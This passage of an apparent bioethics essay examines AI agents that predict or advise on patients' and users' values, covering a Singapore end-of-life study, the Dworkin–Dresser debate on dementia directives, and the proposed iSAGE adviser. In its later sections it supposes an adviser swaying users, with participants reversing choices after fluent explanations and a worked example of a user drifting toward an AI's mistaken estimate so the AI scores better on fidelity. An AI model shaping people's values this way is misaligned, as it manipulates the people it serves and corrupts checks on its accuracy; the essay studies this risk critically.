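After each decision, the agent gave its own recommendation with reasons, and the participant said whether they agreed. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. "Training" meant adding the participant's latest answers and feedback to the next prompt, so the model itself never changed.

Sim and colleagues report 86.7% agreement, but participants said whether they agreed after reading the agent's reasons. The table compares the 86.7% with two other figures, counted from the participants' published choices.

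| Comparison | Out of 75 decisions |
|---|---|
| Participant agreed after reading the agent's reasons | 65 (87%) |
| Agent's recommendation matched the choice the participant had already made | 56 (75%) |
| A fixed rule, CPR in the first two scenarios and not in the last three, would have matched that choice | 53 (71%) |

The agent beat a rule that used no personal information by only three decisions. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may have been too clear-cut to reveal much about individuals.

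In 19 cases the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had chosen, and in nine of those the participant accepted the recommendation. Some may have realized they had missed something, while others may have been swayed by a fluent explanation. One participant valued the agent's ability to "give me words that describe what I'm feeling", which is consistent with either possibility.

Participants were happy to use an agent to rehearse hard choices, record their wishes while they were lucid and start conversations with elderly parents who avoid talking about death. Some would also let it defend those wishes against their families. One woman said she would trust it over relatives who wanted to keep her alive no matter what. A man said he had panicked in his mother's last hours and told the doctor the wrong thing, although she had asked for a quiet death.

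Fewer people would let the agent make the final decision. One man thought a decision about life support too painful for a bot to make, and another trusted only the doctor. A woman who did trust the agent, because she had trained it, still wanted a human witness. Sim and colleagues suggest using the agent as an advocate that repeats and explains the patient's wishes but has no authority to carry them out. This would be a modest role in Singapore, where, under the law, doctors are expected to consider the patient's best interests but don't have to follow a care plan or an appointed proxy on resuscitation.

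One mother's answers show how far the two standards can diverge. She chose CPR in four of the five scenarios, though she knew it often fails, because she wanted her children to know that they had tried. A proxy who considered only her comfort would probably refuse it. A personal model would predict her choices correctly only if it had learned that she cared more about sparing her children guilt than about her own comfort in her last hours.

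### A contented patient and an earlier refusal

Another participant wanted the agent to be a "buddy" that kept up with her changing priorities, yet she preferred the stability of a fixed legal document. Dementia can force a choice between following a patient's current priorities and following a fixed document. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) retells the best-known case, from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Margo had advanced dementia, and a medical student who visited her called her "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks us to imagine that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing everything but palliative care if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

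Dworkin would follow the directive. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) argues that we respect people's choices, even ones that are bad for them, so that they can shape their lives by their own values. This respect can't rest only on the fact that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people smoke when they themselves think they shouldn't. That fact alone would also give little support to a directive about a condition Margo had never experienced. A decision about how one's life should end is a clear example of shaping a life by one's values, and Dworkin calls the authority of such earlier decisions "precedent autonomy".

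Dworkin supports this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing and then begs for one. If the man is competent, his plea is a new decision and doctors should give him the blood. If an accident has deranged him, Dworkin thinks the earlier refusal still stands, because the man can no longer make the kind of decision that would cancel it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin also answers supporters of the best-interests standard by distinguishing experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern whether the things a person values come about. A sailor's wish to have his boat preserved can still be satisfied after he dies. Similarly, Margo keeps her interest in avoiding a life she considered degrading even after she has forgotten it.

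The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser sides with the patient as she is now. As the encyclopedia summarises her 1986 position, a decision made today can affect only the present and future, so it can't help the Margo who signed the directive. Dresser also raises the possibility that dementia changes someone's psychology so much that they become a different person, in which case the directive would be one person's order about another person's life. Dworkin admits that many of his conclusions would fail if that were true, though he believes that identity survives dementia.

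Dresser's practical objections in *Advance Care Planning* don't depend on that question. She warns that people face barriers to an informed choice about dementia, are bad at predicting what life with it will be like, and may harm people who are living with it.

Other philosophers disagree about when a patient's present wishes should have authority. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that Margo's present interests have authority as long as she still values something, such as her family, even if she needs help to act on that value. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends some right for patients to make choices now, because choosing gives them a sense of liberty. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* holds that respecting a person's autonomy means honouring only the desires they still have.

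Each view would require a different model.

| View | What the model should learn from | What it would recommend for Margo |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | What she wrote and chose while competent | Withhold the antibiotics and keep her comfortable |
| Dresser | What she enjoys, fears and responds to now | Give the antibiotics |
| Jaworska | What she still values, even if she can't act on it | Give them if she still cares about something that living would let her have |

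A model that follows Dworkin's view needs a cut-off date for its data. It should include everything up to the point where Margo lost the general capacity to run her life, and nothing after it, since she might have changed her mind as late as the week before. But people with dementia rarely lose that capacity on an identifiable date. Dresser would have little use for a P4 trained on old e-mails, and would need carers' notes on whether Margo eats, smiles or pulls away.

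A developer could choose between these views without noticing. If the model keeps training on new data and gives recent data more weight, its answers will gradually shift from Dworkin's view to Dresser's. Setting a cut-off date for the training data is therefore an ethical choice as well as a technical one, and people should be able to see the date.

Dworkin's argument is weaker for Margo than for the Jehovah's Witness, who will recover from his derangement and be appalled if he has received blood. Dworkin replies that this regret can't be the reason for refusing him, because we would give blood to a competent man who was going to regret it. That shows that future regret isn't enough to override a plea for treatment, but not that an earlier refusal should override one when the patient will never regret being treated. Margo will never regret surviving pneumonia.

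Dresser's argument barely applies to S, who as far as anyone can tell has no present enjoyment to protect. Her past values are nearly the only basis for deciding on her behalf. A P4 is therefore easiest to justify for unconscious patients and hardest to justify for contented ones.

Maya could reduce the conflict by saying in advance whether her earlier or later self should decide. If she writes "treat me if I seem happy", Dworkin and Dresser would both give her the antibiotics. If she writes "ignore my happiness", they would disagree as before, because Dresser's doubts about her original directive apply equally to this instruction. In that case the model should report Maya's earlier wishes and the signs of her present ones separately, rather than combine them into one percentage. The President's Council on Bioethics, a former advisory body to the US president, argued that no legal instrument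 can replace "wise and loving choices, made on the spot". A prediction can't replace them either, so people would still have to decide.

### An adviser for someone who can still answer

Much of this difficulty arises because nobody asked the patient in time. In their reply, Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for a healthy person to correct and approve. The approved draft would be her own statement, so her doctors would not have to guess.

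iSAGE, the adviser in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, would extend this idea to moral life in general. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, object that earlier proposals for moral advisers treat a person's values as fixed, whether the designer supplies them or the user does. They think the self is fairly stable for a while but changes over the years through what people choose and what happens to them. People also remember their past choices in a flattering light, so introspection can miss the change.

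The user would choose what to train iSAGE on, such as questionnaires, conversations about dilemmas and her reflections on ethical questions. When she asked for advice, it would describe the priorities her record suggests and what someone with those priorities would probably do, along with its evidence and degree of confidence. She could reject the description, and she might also learn something by working out why it was wrong.

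In one example, Alex cares deeply about her family and phones her parents every week, but her new job involves long hours and travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and e-mail that her visits are getting further apart, and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also reports that over the past year her priorities have shifted from family and loyalty towards career and success, and shows her how she might change if this continues. Alex can then decide whether she wants to change in that way.

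This suits endorsed values better than a P4 does, because the program presents a pattern and Alex accepts or rejects it. However, nobody has tested whether a model can detect such a shift or distinguish it from a busy year. Alex may be visiting her family less because she values them less, or because she is paying for her father's care.

### An adviser that shapes the values it reports

Giubilini and colleagues mention, and leave open, the concern that iSAGE might override a person's authority over herself and create self-fulfilling prophecies. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose Alex puts a weight of 0.6 on family and 0.4 on career. Her calendar records business trips but not the evenings she spends worrying about her mother, so iSAGE estimates the weight on family at 0.4. Each time she reads its report, her own weight moves a quarter of the way towards that estimate:

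0.6 → 0.55 → 0.51 → 0.48 → 0.46.

After four reports, the error has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.06. The adviser has learned nothing, but it would now score better on any test of fidelity because Alex has changed to match it.

The numbers are invented, but the nine reversals in Singapore make the worry plausible. Each reversal came from a single recommendation by an agent that the person had known for less than a day. An adviser that had read all of someone's messages would probably carry more authority.

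A defender could answer that friends, novels and employers also shape our values, and we don't call the results inauthentic. Giubilini and colleagues themselves hold that people partly create their values by choosing, so Alex may have had no settled ranking of family and career for iSAGE to distort. This is a good reply to the demand that an adviser have no influence, which no adviser could meet. But if Alex's endorsed values don't fully exist until she reflects, and she reflects with iSAGE, then her endorsement isn't independent proof that iSAGE described her correctly.

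It then matters whether she would still endorse the result if she knew how she had reached it. She might accept having changed her mind because iSAGE reminded her of a promise to her father, but would be less likely to if the reason was that her calendar doesn't record worry.

Sim and colleagues' workshops asked people to choose before the agent spoke. Without that step, the nine reversals would have looked like ordinary agreement. An adviser should also ask for the patient's choice before it speaks, and keep her answers from before and after. This is especially important if the record will one day train a P4, because otherwise the adviser's influence would be recorded as the patient's own wishes, and nobody could ask her about it.

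### Helping someone pursue bad values

The other objection applies even if the adviser is perfectly accurate. Suppose a manager says he believes in fairness but regularly takes credit for his team's work. iSAGE would show him the discrepancy. Giubilini and colleagues say that this can motivate a change in "either ideals or actions", and they count restoring consistency as a benefit. But the manager could restore it by giving up on fairness. He would then be less hypocritical but a worse boss, and the adviser would help him plan according to his new values.

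The same could happen to good people. Giubilini and colleagues worry that an environmentalist who learns how far she falls short of her ideal might abandon the cause altogether, even though the ideal had some good effects while she failed to live up to it.

They suggest that iSAGE could consult a model of someone the user regards as a moral role model, such as the philosopher Peter Singer. That might broaden Alex's outlook. It would help the manager less, because he picks his own role models and may admire someone even more ruthless.

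Fixed limits help only in extreme cases. The language model's maker can stop it from assisting with fraud, and hard ethics can exclude whatever is illegal, but taking credit for a colleague's idea is usually neither fraudulent nor illegal. To oppose the manager here, the adviser would need a principle the manager hasn't chosen, such as "point out who would be harmed". That principle seems worth imposing, because it gives him information he can ignore and represents the interests of people who never agreed to his values. If he reads that two of his staff have lost promotions because of him and still endorses what he does, then his endorsed values are bad, and a faithful model of them will be bad too.

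The claim that iSAGE would make people morally better therefore needs a standard beyond the user's own endorsement. Substituted judgment needs such a standard much less, because the patient usually bears the main consequences of the choice. S may have wanted something her doctors consider foolish, but the choice was about her own life, whereas the manager's career choices also affect his team.
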